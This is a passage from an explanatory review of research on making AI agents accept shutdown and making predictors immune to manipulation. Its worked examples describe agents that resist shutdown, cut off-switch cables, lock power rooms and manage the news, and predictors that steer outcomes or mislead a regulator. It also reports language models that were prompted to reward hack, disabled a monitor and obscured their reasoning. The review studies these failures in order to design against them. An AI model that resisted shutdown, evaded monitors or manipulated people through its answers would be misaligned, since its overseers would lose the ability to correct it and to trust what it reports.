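He illustrates this with an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it resists shutdown, it loses one paperclip but makes a late shutdown much more likely.

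| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 | 2 |
| Probability of a late shutdown | 10% | 90% |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 1.2 if it doesn't. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at either length, so it allows shutdown.

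Similar reasoning would be a mistake for most people. Thornley cites an example in which a shady character asks a driver for $10 to protect a parked car. Whether or not somebody smashes the windscreen, the driver would rather not have paid. But the driver should pay, because paying makes the damage much less likely and an intact windscreen is worth more than $10. The paperclip agent has no reason to give up paperclips for a longer trajectory, because it doesn't prefer a long one to a short one.

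Neutrality doesn't settle every choice. An agent that manages a user's money might be able to earn $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. The first option is better if shutdown comes early and the second is better if it comes late. With some further conditions, Thornley derives a stronger rule, on which the agent chooses option *X* over option *Y* whenever

$$\sum_{l} u_l(X_l) > \sum_{l} u_l(Y_l)$$

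Here *X*<sub>l</sub> is what *X* leads to if the trajectory has length *l*, and *u*<sub>l</sub> is the agent's utility function for trajectories of that length. The sum doesn't include the probabilities of the different lengths. If a dollar counts equally at every length, taking $1 now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits. Thornley describes an agent that follows this rule as maximising expected utility while certain that it can't affect its chance of shutdown at any moment. It plans much like a causally indifferent agent, but does so because of gaps in its preferences.

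### Training for neutrality

To produce these gaps, trainers reduce an agent's reward when it repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length, and prevent it from observing or remembering the lengths it chose before. The agent then does best by choosing lengths at random. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested this in small gridworlds, where the agent collected coins and could step on a button that delayed its shutdown. The researchers measured the agent's neutrality, which is highest when it is equally likely to end up with each available length, and its usefulness, which compares the coins it collected with the most it could have collected in the time it had. Agents trained this way came close to the maximum on both.

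This is good evidence that agents in tiny worlds can be trained to choose randomly between lengths, but much weaker evidence about agents that can't be sure how long they will run. Thornley's argument about resistance concerns agents of the second kind.

Thorstad objects that the usefulness measure leaves out a loss. In his example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button for three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. An agent trained for neutrality presses it only about half the time, but still gets the maximum usefulness score whenever it makes the best of the time it has. The loss grows without limit as more coins are added to the longer game. Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues recognise that the expected number of coins is closer to what people normally mean by usefulness. He calls the loss a high "safety tax". It could also affect agents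 outside gridworlds. If trainers treated a flat battery as a kind of shutdown, a neutral warehouse robot wouldn't make a detour to the charger just to keep running.

Neutrality also prevents resistance only when resisting uses resources, such as time or energy, that the agent could have used for its goal. Thornley thinks resisting almost always does. One exception is an agent that builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. This is incidental influence. Thornley proposes having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

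Another exception arises when the agent treats its own survival as evidence of its power. Suppose that if it resisted shutdown and kept running, it would conclude that it was powerful enough to make 10 paperclips. Resisting then gives 0 paperclips if shutdown comes early and 10 if it comes late, while allowing shutdown gives 1 and 3. If paperclips count equally whether shutdown comes early or late, Thornley's stronger rule favors resisting, with a total of 10 against 4. This is a form of managing the news, and Thornley notes that it can arise even in agents that rank their acts by causal efficacy.

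He answers that such an agent would resist only weakly. Surviving after hardly any effort would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would prefer to make hardly any. In his example, such slight resistance raises the chance of a late shutdown only from 10% to 10.01%. He also expects that surviving after allowing shutdown would usually be better news than surviving after resisting, since it would suggest that people were willing to let the agent pursue its goal. Both answers are plausible, but they are predictions about what agents will believe, and neutrality doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

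### Uncertainty about what people want

An agent can also defer to people because of its goal. In the *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, a robot can go ahead with a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The robot wants whatever the person wants but is unsure what that is.

Suppose the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the warehouse owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the owner knows which case it is, she will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the robot waits.

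Whether the robot defers depends on how much it trusts her judgment. If she would make the wrong decision half the time, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1, and the robot would do better to go ahead. It would also gain nothing by waiting if it were certain the plan was good. Nayebi cites a later result that giving the person more information, or the robot less, can make the robot less willing to wait. Hudson points out a more basic limitation: the robot must already be trying to do what the person wants, and getting it to do so is an unsolved problem.

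### Settling safety before the task

Nayebi keeps the off-switch game but doesn't rely on the robot's uncertainty. He divides its reward into five parts, which he calls heads, and ranks them:

1. *Deference* gives +1 for waiting for the person's decision and −1 for going ahead or switching off.
2. *Switch access* deducts points for any change in the predicted chance that the off-switch works.
3. *Truthfulness* gives +1 if everything the robot tells the person is true, and −1 otherwise.
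4. *Low impact* deducts points for changes in how well the robot could achieve other goals, as in attainable utility preservation.
5. *Task reward* scores the work itself.

The robot maximises a weighted sum of these scores. The gaps between the weights must be large enough that the lower-weighted scores can't outweigh the ones that protect people. Suppose task rewards range from −1 to 1, and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. A lie changes the truthfulness score from +1 to −1, which lowers the sum by 8 points. A lie could gain at most 3 points for low impact and 2 for the task, so the robot never lies. Nayebi proves that in a single round, a robot with suitable weights always waits, tells the truth, leaves the switch alone and does its task as well as these limits allow.

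If this robot thinks the owner will make a mistake, the task head still rewards it for going ahead without her, but the deference head gives it a stronger reason to wait. The method therefore works like a penalty that the designer has made larger than any possible gain. In a single round, the five weighted scores add up to one number, so the protection comes from what the heads score and the gaps between their weights, not from keeping the heads separate.

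The heads also have to score the right things. The truthfulness head checks whether each sentence is true, so it doesn't stop the robot from choosing true sentences that mislead. Nayebi expects designers to learn the heads from data, and he gives a limit on how often the resulting robot will fail. The limit depends on the largest error in the learned score in any situation and on how far the robot's planning falls short of optimal. With the weights above and errors of 0.01 in both, the limit on the chance of failure is about 12% at best.

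Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility.

### Scoring each action as if the agent had refused

Hudson takes an existing objective and converts it into a corrigible one. His *corrigibility transformation* works on any objective that doesn't value the agent's present goal for its own sake. It has four steps:

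1. Each action receives an immediate reward equal to the total reward that the agent predicts the action will lead to under the original objective. The agent ignores all later rewards.
2. The agent gains the ability to refuse updates, including orders to shut down, at no cost.
3. The prediction assumes that the agent refuses, whether or not it really does.
4. The agent receives a small bonus for accepting.

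The new reward is

$$R_C(s,a_i) = Q_G(s,a_0) + \delta\,[i=1]$$

Here *a*<sub>0</sub> means taking action *a* and refusing updates, and *a*<sub>1</sub> means taking the same action and accepting them. *Q*<sub>G</sub>(*s*, *a*<sub>0</sub>) is the predicted total under the original objective *G* if the agent refuses them. The bonus δ applies only if the agent accepts updates.

The first step alone doesn't change which action is best, because an action that protects the agent's goal then has a high predicted reward. The second step makes other kinds of resistance wasteful, since the agent could refuse without losing any reward. The third step makes refusing worth no more than accepting, and the fourth makes accepting slightly better.

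Suppose the warehouse robot's bonus is 0.5. As before, the job is worth 10, there is a 40% chance of an order to stop, and cutting the cable lowers the job's value by 1.

| What the robot does | Original objective | Transformed objective |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the cable and refuses orders | 10 | 10 |
| Leaves the cable and accepts orders | 6 | 10.5 |
| Cuts the cable and refuses orders | 9 | 9 |
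| Cuts the cable and accepts orders | 9 | 9.5 |

The robot now leaves the cable alone and stops when somebody orders it to. It also has no reason to provoke an order, because its score is calculated as if it would ignore one. The utility-indifferent agent built an arm to press its own button after bad news, but building such an arm wouldn't raise this robot's score.

Hudson defines a goal as corrigible if guaranteeing that the agent keeps it through every update would not change which actions are best. He proves that transformed goals have this property and that, until the first update, the agent does as well by its original objective as it would have without the transformation. This assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions, not to its goal. In practice, he expects people to cooperate more with an agent they can correct.

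The guarantee covers only updates that arrive through channels the designers have designated. It also requires that interfering with those channels leave the robot at least slightly worse off, because a robot that lost nothing by cutting the cable would have no reason to leave it intact.

Suppose the order is a message on the robot's screen, and the owner will cut the warehouse's power if the robot ignores it. The robot's score assumes that it refuses the message, so the prediction includes the power cut. This gives the robot a reason to lock the power room in advance. Designers could prevent this by making the power cut a designated channel too, but Hudson's scheme requires that the robot be able to refuse anything that comes through a designated channel, and an emergency cut-off is useful because the robot can't refuse it. Taylor's causally indifferent agent had a similar reason to stop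 people from bombing it when its button jammed.

### Hudson's gridworlds and language models

Hudson trained agents in a gridworld where they had to cross two tiles on the way to a goal. Each tile triggered a shutdown 90% of the time, unless the agent first pressed a button to disable that tile. Only one tile was a designated channel, and most of the agents could refuse its orders. Hudson wanted the agents to obey the designated tile and disable only the other one.

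Agents with the transformed objective accepted shutdown in 89% of runs when both tiles were active and in 92% when only the designated tile was. Since the tile gave an order only 90% of the time, they accepted nearly every order. Ordinary agents, and agents with an added reward for shutting down, accepted in fewer than 10% of runs. Hudson also built agents that couldn't refuse. As the theory predicts, they resisted in another way: they pressed the button that disabled the designated tile in 62.5% of runs when both tiles were active and in 80% when only the designated tile was.

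Contrary to the theory's prediction, one set of agents walked on to the goal when the tile failed to give a shutdown order. They received 128 points for accepting shutdown and only 32 for reaching the goal, so their best policy was to keep stepping back onto the tile until it gave the order.

In a second gridworld, agents earned 1 point for each fruit they picked. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. Agents with the transformed objective accepted 95% to 98% of updates, depending on how much fruit there was. Agents given a large reward for accepting did almost as well when fruit was plentiful, accepting 96% of updates, but accepted only 74% when it was scarce. Agents that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.33 supervised fruits, compared with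 7.82 for ordinary agents.

Hudson then tested three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on 64 programming tasks from ImpossibleBench. A model can pass the tests for these tasks only by *reward hacking*, which here means exploiting flaws in the tests instead of solving the problem. In every prompt, Hudson told the models to reward hack and told them that another model was monitoring their reasoning and would stop their code from running if it detected reward hacking. Some prompts also explained how to disable the monitor.

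| | Original goal, no way to disable the monitor | Original goal, monitor can be disabled | Transformed goal, monitor can be disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to obscure their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

Hudson wanted the rate of reward hacking to stay steady, as it did, because the transformation is supposed to keep the original goal and remove only the resistance to oversight. But the models got the transformed goal from a prompt, not from training on the transformed reward. The prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to disable it. The drop from 73.4% to 1.0% therefore shows that the models could follow that instruction, not that they had lost a reason to disable the monitor. Hudson also didn't compare the result with a prompt that only told them to leave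 the monitor on.

The decline in obscured reasoning is more interesting, because the transformed goal didn't mention it. However, the original goal told the models to pass the tests without getting caught, and the transformed goal left out "without getting caught", which could explain some or all of the decline. Most of the obscured reasoning also came from Kimi-K2.5, which tried it in 42% of its successful hacks when it couldn't disable the monitor, compared with less than 4% for the other two models. The monitor still caught almost every hack.

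This kind of test can show whether a model understands the transformed goal well enough to act on it. Testing whether the goal would persist through training, or when the model faces temptations that the prompt doesn't mention, requires models trained on the transformed reward. Hudson suggests experimenting with such models next.

### What a non-consequentialist goal can still reward

Hudson calls a goal *interruptible* if it is corrigible and the possibility that someone will stop an action partway through never changes which actions are best. He calls a goal *non-consequentialist* if it is myopic and its score depends only on the present state and the action, not on the state that follows. He proves that every interruptible goal is non-consequentialist when the agent has a rich enough set of actions. A set is rich enough if, for every action, it contains another that brings a sufficiently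 large chance of an update but otherwise leads to nearly the same results.

Suppose the warehouse robot's reward depends on where a crate ends up. If somebody stops the robot halfway, what happens next affects the reward, and changing it could make a worse route score as well as the best one. The robot's choice of route would then depend on what it expected an interruption to do. An interruption can't change a score that is final before the robot moves.

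The theorem allows a safe agent to care about outcomes, because the score of an action can be a prediction of its outcome, as it is in Hudson's method. The heating system from earlier expects 8 points if it only runs the heater and 9.8 if it also locks the employee out. With a bonus of 0.5 for accepting updates, the transformed scores are 8.5 and 10.3. The system still locks the employee out because the transformation removes only its reason to resist correction, not its reasons to influence everything else.

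A non-consequentialist goal isn't always corrigible either. The first step of Hudson's method produces a non-consequentialist goal, but Hudson notes that it still rewards the same goal-preserving actions as the original goal. Corrigibility comes from assuming that the agent has refused, which removes any credit for avoiding an update.

Fixing the score before the action also means that the agent gains nothing by tampering with the reward mechanism, because it can't affect its reward for an action after choosing it. Hudson proves that this holds even if training goes wrong in certain ways and the agent comes to value the reward itself. If designers don't need to stop an agent in the middle of an action, they could give it a goal that is both corrigible and consequentialist, as long as updates take effect only between actions. But Hudson argues that this wouldn't prevent tampering, because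 an agent doesn't have to tamper through a designated channel.

### Small chances, new agents and broken cables

Hudson thinks POST-agency can make agents perform worse. He also thinks it falls short of corrigibility, because an agent treats even a tiny chance of continuing after a shutdown order as a certainty.

Suppose the warehouse robot has received an order to stop and has one minute left. The order has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, in which case the robot will run all afternoon. The robot can put its crate down safely, which is worth 2 either way, or fetch tools for the afternoon, which is worth 5 if it keeps running and nothing if it stops. Under Thornley's stronger rule, putting down the crate scores 2 + 2 = 4 and fetching the tools scores 0 + 5 = 5. The robot therefore fetches the tools, even though doing so has an expected value of only 0.0005.

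Fetching the tools doesn't make this robot any more likely to keep running, so it isn't resisting shutdown and Thornley's main claim still holds. But the robot is spending its last minute on the wrong thing. His method lets trainers choose how much each length counts, so they could give less weight to lengths they expect to be rare. That would help only partly, because an order to stop immediately changes how likely each length is, while the weights stay the same.

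New agents are a problem for both proposals. Thornley acknowledges the concern that a neutral agent might build others that resist shutdown, which he credits partly to Hudson. He replies that the easiest way for an agent to make a capable new agent is to copy itself, and the copies would also be neutral. Making a different kind of agent would probably require a training process, which people could watch for. This reply is less reassuring if the agent can hire an AI system that another company has already trained.

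Hudson would penalize an agent for creating another agent without a corrigible goal, and the penalty would be larger than anything the first agent could ever gain by creating it. This works only if the designers can list the actions that create such agents. He suggests that, for now, they could approximate the list with actions that train a neural network on a goal that isn't corrigible.

None of these proposals, as it stands, would make the robot repair its shutdown cable. Under Hudson's transformation, a repair that lowers the value of the job from 10 to 9.9 lowers the robot's score by the same amount. A neutral agent won't accept a loss to make a repair whose only effect is to make an early shutdown more likely. Nayebi's switch-access head deducts points for any change in whether the switch works, so, taken literally, it discourages repairs as much as damage. Designers would have to reward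 maintenance separately, as they would with utility indifference.

### How hard the problem is

Thorstad asks whether the problem is as hard as these proposals assume. He considers the narrower problem of designing an agent that shuts down on request when its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe, doesn't try to prevent such requests, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An existential catastrophe is one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An agent that insisted on finishing some maths problems before shutting down might still meet these conditions.

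He argues that Thornley's theorem doesn't show that this narrower problem is hard, because it describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk than leave it, but drops it when he says so. A request to stop can change an AI agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, as in the off-switch game. It also matters directly to an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes. Such an agent won't be indifferent between obeying a request and sabotaging the button after receiving one, so Thornley's sixth assumption fails.

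A weakness in this argument is that an agent may act before anyone asks. If a robot cuts its cable on Monday, it never receives Tuesday's order, which would have given it new information. Thorstad's conditions rule out preventing requests, so his argument works only if the agent foresees that people would object and cares enough to leave the cable alone. He thinks those who expect catastrophe should have to show that agents will be badly confused about people's wishes or largely unconcerned with them.

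Thornley designed POST-agency for cases where training fails to produce that concern. He calls it a third line of defence, after training agents to do what people want and training them to be averse to resisting shutdown. He and Thorstad therefore disagree mainly about how likely the first two are to fail and how much performance is worth giving up for the third.

Tests on existing models don't settle this. In experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses, three of thirteen models usually kept working on maths problems despite a warning that they were about to shut down. Other researchers eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a method that inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent's work. The agent can verify who sent the request, which makes a refusal easier to interpret because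 doubt about the sender is a less likely explanation.

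## Predictors that gain nothing from what their predictions cause

Instead of constraining an agent, designers can build an *oracle*, a system that only answers questions. But people act on its answers, so an oracle can still influence outcomes. If its score depends on those outcomes, it may score higher by choosing answers for their effects.

### A forecast that can cause a bank run

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* for a prediction whose publication changes the probability of what it predicts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who expect a run withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely.

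Suppose that when the newspaper publishes a probability *p*, the chance of a run becomes

$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p-0.05)(p-0.5)(p-0.95)$$

This rule has the same form as the one Oesterheld and colleagues use, with different numbers. A forecast is *self-consistent* if it is still correct after people have read it, so that *f*(*p*) = *p*. Here the self-consistent forecasts are 5%, 50% and 95%. If the newspaper publishes 5%, few depositors worry and the chance of a run is 5%, but if it publishes 95%, depositors panic and the chance is 95%.

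Suppose also that the engineers score the predictor by squared error, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. A forecast of 30% then loses 0.7² = 0.49 if there is a run and 0.3² = 0.09 if there isn't. Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a predictor that can't affect the outcome does best by reporting the probability it believes.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected loss |
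|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6% | 0.036 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 30% | 25.1% | 0.191 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |
| 100% | 96.4% | 0.036 |

The forecasts of 5%, 50% and 95% are equally accurate, but 50% has a much higher expected loss because the outcome is hardest to predict. A predictor scored on what happens after publication therefore gains by steering depositors away from 50%, and it gains exactly as much by causing a panic (95%) as by calming everyone down (5%). Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that this incentive is dangerous in the extreme, because dead people are much easier to predict than living ones.

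The table also shows that the predictor does best with an inaccurate forecast. If it publishes 4% instead of 5%, the chance of a run falls to about 4.6%. The small error adds only 0.00004 to the expected loss, but the outcome is now easier to predict, so the total falls from 0.0475 to 0.0442. The expected loss keeps falling as the predictor lowers its forecast to 0%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is a situation with only one self-consistent forecast in which some other forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. In their simulations with squared error, forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10%. For yes-or-no questions, they can design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as they like to a self-consistent one,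 provided that forecasts have only a limited influence on outcomes, but they prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Even under such rules, a predictor facing several self-consistent forecasts could still gain by choosing the one that leads to the most predictable outcome.

Engineers can avoid rewarding this choice by retraining the predictor each week to match the chance of a run after last week's forecast, giving it no credit for changing that chance. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures of this kind lead to forecasts that are self-consistent or nearly so. In the bank example, a predictor that starts at 40% moves to 37% and eventually settles at 5%, while one that starts at 60% climbs to 95%. Neither is trained to steer anyone, but the second still ends up forecasting a panic that its own forecasts helped to cause.

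### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose a random device seals the bank forecast in one week out of every hundred. At the end of that week, the engineers score the forecast against what happened. In the other weeks, the newspaper publishes the forecast and nobody scores it, so a published forecast that starts a panic earns the predictor nothing.

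This is a path-specific objective in which the delicate state is what depositors have read and the baseline is that they have read nothing. The predictor does best by reporting the chance of a run in a week when no forecast is published. If that chance is 20% and the newspaper publishes it, the formula above gives a 15% chance of a run, so the forecast is too high once depositors have read it.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions because an answer that assumes the reader never learned it describes a situation the reader is not in. This hardly matters for a forecast of tomorrow's rain, but it matters a great deal for a bank run, where the outcome depends on what depositors believe.

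The method also needs outcomes that engineers can check while the answer stays sealed. They could check a forecast this way, but they couldn't tell whether a plan to rescue the bank works if nobody has read it. Each score must depend on one week alone. If the predictor maximized its total score over many weeks, it could gain by publishing something alarming this week to make a later, sealed week easier to predict.

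### Setting predictors against each other

A forecast affects a bank through what people do after reading it, so Hudson considers asking what would happen under each action they might take. Once the question specifies the action, the answer cannot change the outcome by changing the action. But the answers to several such questions can still affect which action people choose.

Suppose a regulator can lend the bank money, which would prevent a run 50% of the time, or limit withdrawals, which would prevent one 25% of the time. The regulator asks a predictor for both probabilities and will choose the action with the higher one. If the predictor reports both accurately, the regulator lends and the predictor's expected loss is 0.25. If it instead reports 20% for lending and the accurate 25% for limiting withdrawals, the regulator limits withdrawals and the predictor's expected loss falls to 0.1875,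 because whether a run happens is then easier to predict. The predictor therefore gains by misleading the regulator into the worse choice.

The percentages come from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, which Hudson discusses. They proved that, with a single predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the decision-maker always picks the action that looks best. Designers could instead reward the predictor according to how good the outcome is, but they would then have to write down what counts as good. They could also have the regulator choose at random, giving every action some chance, but the regulator would then have to be willing to take terrible actions occasionally.

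Hudson instead uses at least two predictors and scores each one against the others:

$$S_i = s_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s_j$$

Here *s*<sub>i</sub> is predictor *i*'s ordinary accuracy score for the action the regulator took, and *n* is the number of predictors. With two predictors, each one's result is its own accuracy score minus the other's. An outcome that is easy to predict raises both accuracy scores equally, so neither predictor gains by bringing it about.

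When predictors disagree about an action, the regulator in Hudson's main version believes the most favourable forecast. Suppose one predictor reports a 20% chance that lending will work and the other honestly reports 50%. The regulator lends, and the dishonest predictor has an expected loss of 0.34 against its rival's 0.25, so it scores −0.09. If both report 20%, the regulator limits withdrawals and both score 0, but either could then switch to reporting 50%, which would make the regulator lend, and score 0.09. A predictor would also lose by exaggerating. If it claimed a 60% chance that limits on withdrawals would work, the regulator would impose them and the predictor would score about −0.12 against an honest rival.

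Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no predictor could do better by changing its own report, the regulator takes the best action and all the predictors report honestly about that action. He also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can achieve that result. He concludes that honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident.

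The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. A predictor that knew more than its rival about lending, but no more about withdrawals, would expect to win by a larger margin when the regulator lends, so it would have a reason to steer the regulator towards lending. Hudson names differences in information as the main gap in the theory. He thinks the problem is less serious when both forecasts come from one model.

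The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. In one of his examples, a professor asks for forecasts about several restaurants without specifying the dishes. A predictor could then influence what the professor orders, for instance by forecasting a disappointing lunch so that the professor picks something cheap. Adding the dishes makes the list much longer, but the professor can search it by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking which half contains the better choice. A list of 1,000 meals takes about ten comparisons.

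Predictors have only a weak incentive to be honest about actions the regulator doesn't take, because nobody finds out what those actions would have done. This would be a problem for engineers who wanted to use all the forecasts to train another system, but not for a regulator who only wants to choose well. Hudson shows that adding a little randomness to the choice of action helps, and that the regulator can limit the randomness to actions they would be willing to take.

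Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately training the predictors with credit for influencing the decision-maker's choice. Without zero-sum scoring, they became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose, but their accuracy across all the actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both measures of accuracy kept rising. In another test, zero-sum scoring reduced manipulation that a model had already learned. The version that compared two different forecasts from the same model did this faster than simply removing the credit for influence. Hudson calls the setting a toy and wants to repeat the tests with real data.

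### Taking away the choice of answer

Heitzig would let forecasts influence people, because that is why people consult an oracle. He worries about how the oracle chooses when several answers are self-consistent. If it could truthfully publish 5%, 50% or 95%, its choice would affect what happens to the bank, and a capable system might learn to choose for its own ends. He proposes that the oracle publish a set of probabilities, selected by a rule that leaves it no choice.

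An obvious rule would be to publish the smallest set that contains the chance of a run resulting from its publication. But 5% alone passes this test and so does 95% alone, so there is no single smallest set. Publishing "somewhere between 0% and 100%" always passes too, but it is useless. Heitzig therefore uses a stricter condition:

$$C = \{\, f(C') : C' \subseteq C \,\}$$

Here *C* is the published set, *C*′ is any part of it, including the empty set, which stands for no answer, and *f*(*C*′) is the chance of a run if depositors act as though *C*′ had been the answer. The published set must contain exactly the chances that could result if depositors acted on some part of it. Heitzig proves that a smallest set of this kind always exists, that it is never empty, and that it contains a single number when the forecast has no effect.

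In the bank example, the chance of a run is 20% if no forecast is published. Publishing 20% would lower it to 15%, publishing 15% would lower it to 11%, and so on towards 5%. Suppose the forecast must be a range, and that publishing a range never makes the chance of a run higher or lower than publishing any single number in that range could. The forecast is then 5% to 20%, which runs from the limit of the sequence to its starting point.

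This range leaves out 50% and 95%, though both are self-consistent. If depositors had been more nervous and the chance without a forecast had been 60%, the answer would have been 60% to 95%. Heitzig also defines a variant that includes every self-consistent forecast. In the bank example it gives 5% to 95%, which would be little help to a depositor. He regards the choice between the two versions as open, but the designers make it before anyone asks a question.

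Without the restriction to ranges, the answer can be awkward. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and vague answers unsettle her. The smallest set consists of a band from 10% to about 26% and scattered points above it.

A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to estimate how people would react to each possible answer. The newspaper publishes only one answer a week, so only one estimate a week can be checked against an actual outcome. Heitzig lists this as an open question. His rule stops the oracle from choosing among answers once the estimates are in place, but whatever produces the estimates could still shift the answer by biasing them to its advantage. The scheme therefore needs a predictor with no stake in the result.

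### Training towards a fixed target

Bengio and colleagues try to specify such a predictor as the central part of a design they call Scientist AI. Its target is a *Bayesian posterior*, the probability of a statement given a prior and a dataset. The *prior* assigns a probability to every causal model of the world that the system could express, usually favoring simpler models. The engineers fix the dataset before training. Once they have chosen both, every question has one correct answer, which doesn't depend on what anybody would like to happen. Bengio and colleagues call an answer "honest" if it is close to this target, so an honest answer can still be false if the data are poor.

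To keep the predictor from picking up human drives by imitating human writing, Bengio and colleagues would first convert the training data into statements that are true as they stand. They would enter direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts, and nearly everything else as a report that somebody made a claim. If a bank's chairman writes "our bank is sound", the dataset records that the chairman wrote this on a certain date. The predictor has to estimate the probability of a separate, unobserved statement, that the bank is sound. A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might account for the data. When it deals with a report of a claim, one of these must be the claim itself.

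The user can then ask whether the bank is sound without getting an imitation of what bank chairmen tend to write. This relies on the predictor giving the plain statement its ordinary meaning, even in subjects where the dataset contains almost only reports. Bengio and colleagues expect it to do so because one fact, such as the bank being unsound, can explain many people's reports, while treating each report separately explains much less. They present this as an assumption that engineers would have to test, for example by checking that translating or rephrasing the question doesn't change the answer.

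Training must be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that nothing in the objective, the updates or the choice between model versions may reward a predictor for the effects of its published answers. Suppose the newspaper trains ten versions, publishes forecasts from each for a year and keeps the most accurate. The rule forbids this selection method because a version that caused a bank run by forecasting one would score well. The engineers may compare the versions only on the fixed dataset. They may add the year's events to a larger dataset for a later training run, where those events count as evidence like any other.

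Lu and Bengio (2026) write in *AI Safety* that the predictor can forecast how an action would change the world, but causing that change doesn't improve its training score. It is like a spectator who predicts the winner of a race but gains nothing by tripping the runners.

Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement formally. They consider swaps of possible futures that leave the past and the prior unchanged, and they require training to treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart in the same way. In one example, a counter moves one step left or right at a time. The published probability of a step to the right sets the actual probability, within limits, so many different forecasts would be accurate and a predictor could steer the counter by choosing among them. Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged. A predictor that respects this symmetry must push left at +3 as hard as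 it pushes right at −3, so it can't drive the counter to +5 from both positions.

The predictor could still drive the counter to 0, which the swap leaves unchanged. Bengio and colleagues note this and add that the protection is limited by the number of such symmetries. They also accept that the requirement is hard to check from a system's behaviour. Engineers would mostly have to verify it by inspecting the training process.

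### Who picks the forecast

The predictor must also be able to predict what would follow from publishing each possible answer. It treats a published answer as an intervention, as the causally indifferent agent treated a shutdown order. When asked how likely a bank run is if the newspaper publishes 50%, the predictor doesn't treat the 50% as evidence that the bank was already in trouble.

An outer program, which Bengio and colleagues call the Scaffold, then decides what to publish. It can search for figures that satisfy

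$$q = Q(\text{run} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{publish } q))$$

where *Q* is the predictor's estimate and *q* is the published figure. In the bank example it finds 5%, 50% and 95%. It must choose among them by a written rule that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. That rule selects 5%. If no figure is self-consistent, the program can publish the one that comes closest.

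The program also checks each answer for harm before releasing it. It compares the odds of a harmful event with and without publication, and withholds the answer if publishing it would raise the natural logarithm of the odds by more than a set threshold. Without a forecast, the odds of a run are 1 to 4. Publishing 50% would make them 1 to 1, an increase of 1.39 in the logarithm, and publishing 95% would make them 19 to 1, an increase of 4.33. With a threshold of 0.5, the program would withhold both forecasts. It would release a forecast of 5%, because publishing that lowers the odds. The check assumes that publishing nothing is the safe option, which would be false for a flood warning.

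The system as a whole therefore still chooses an answer for its effects. It publishes 5% partly because a forecast of 95% would ruin the bank. But people wrote the rule for this choice and can read it, whereas a preference inside a neural network would be hard to find. Heitzig offers his set-valued rule as another way to make the choice, which requires no judgment about harm. But he notes that the predictor in this design has a single correct target even if several forecasts are self-consistent, so his rule would apply only to the outer program. He also notes that this program is built to publish one answer, not a set.

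### The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor

An honest target doesn't guarantee an honest predictor, because training may stop before it reaches the target or may produce a dangerous predictor on the way. Bengio and colleagues try to limit the chance of getting a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, with the harm check in place, would raise the log-odds of a specified harmful event by more than a chosen limit compared with a system that never answers. They use the honest posterior to measure the increase.

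They then group all possible predictors by their training loss, so that each group contains predictors that are about equally far from the target. Their theorem states that at every step of training,

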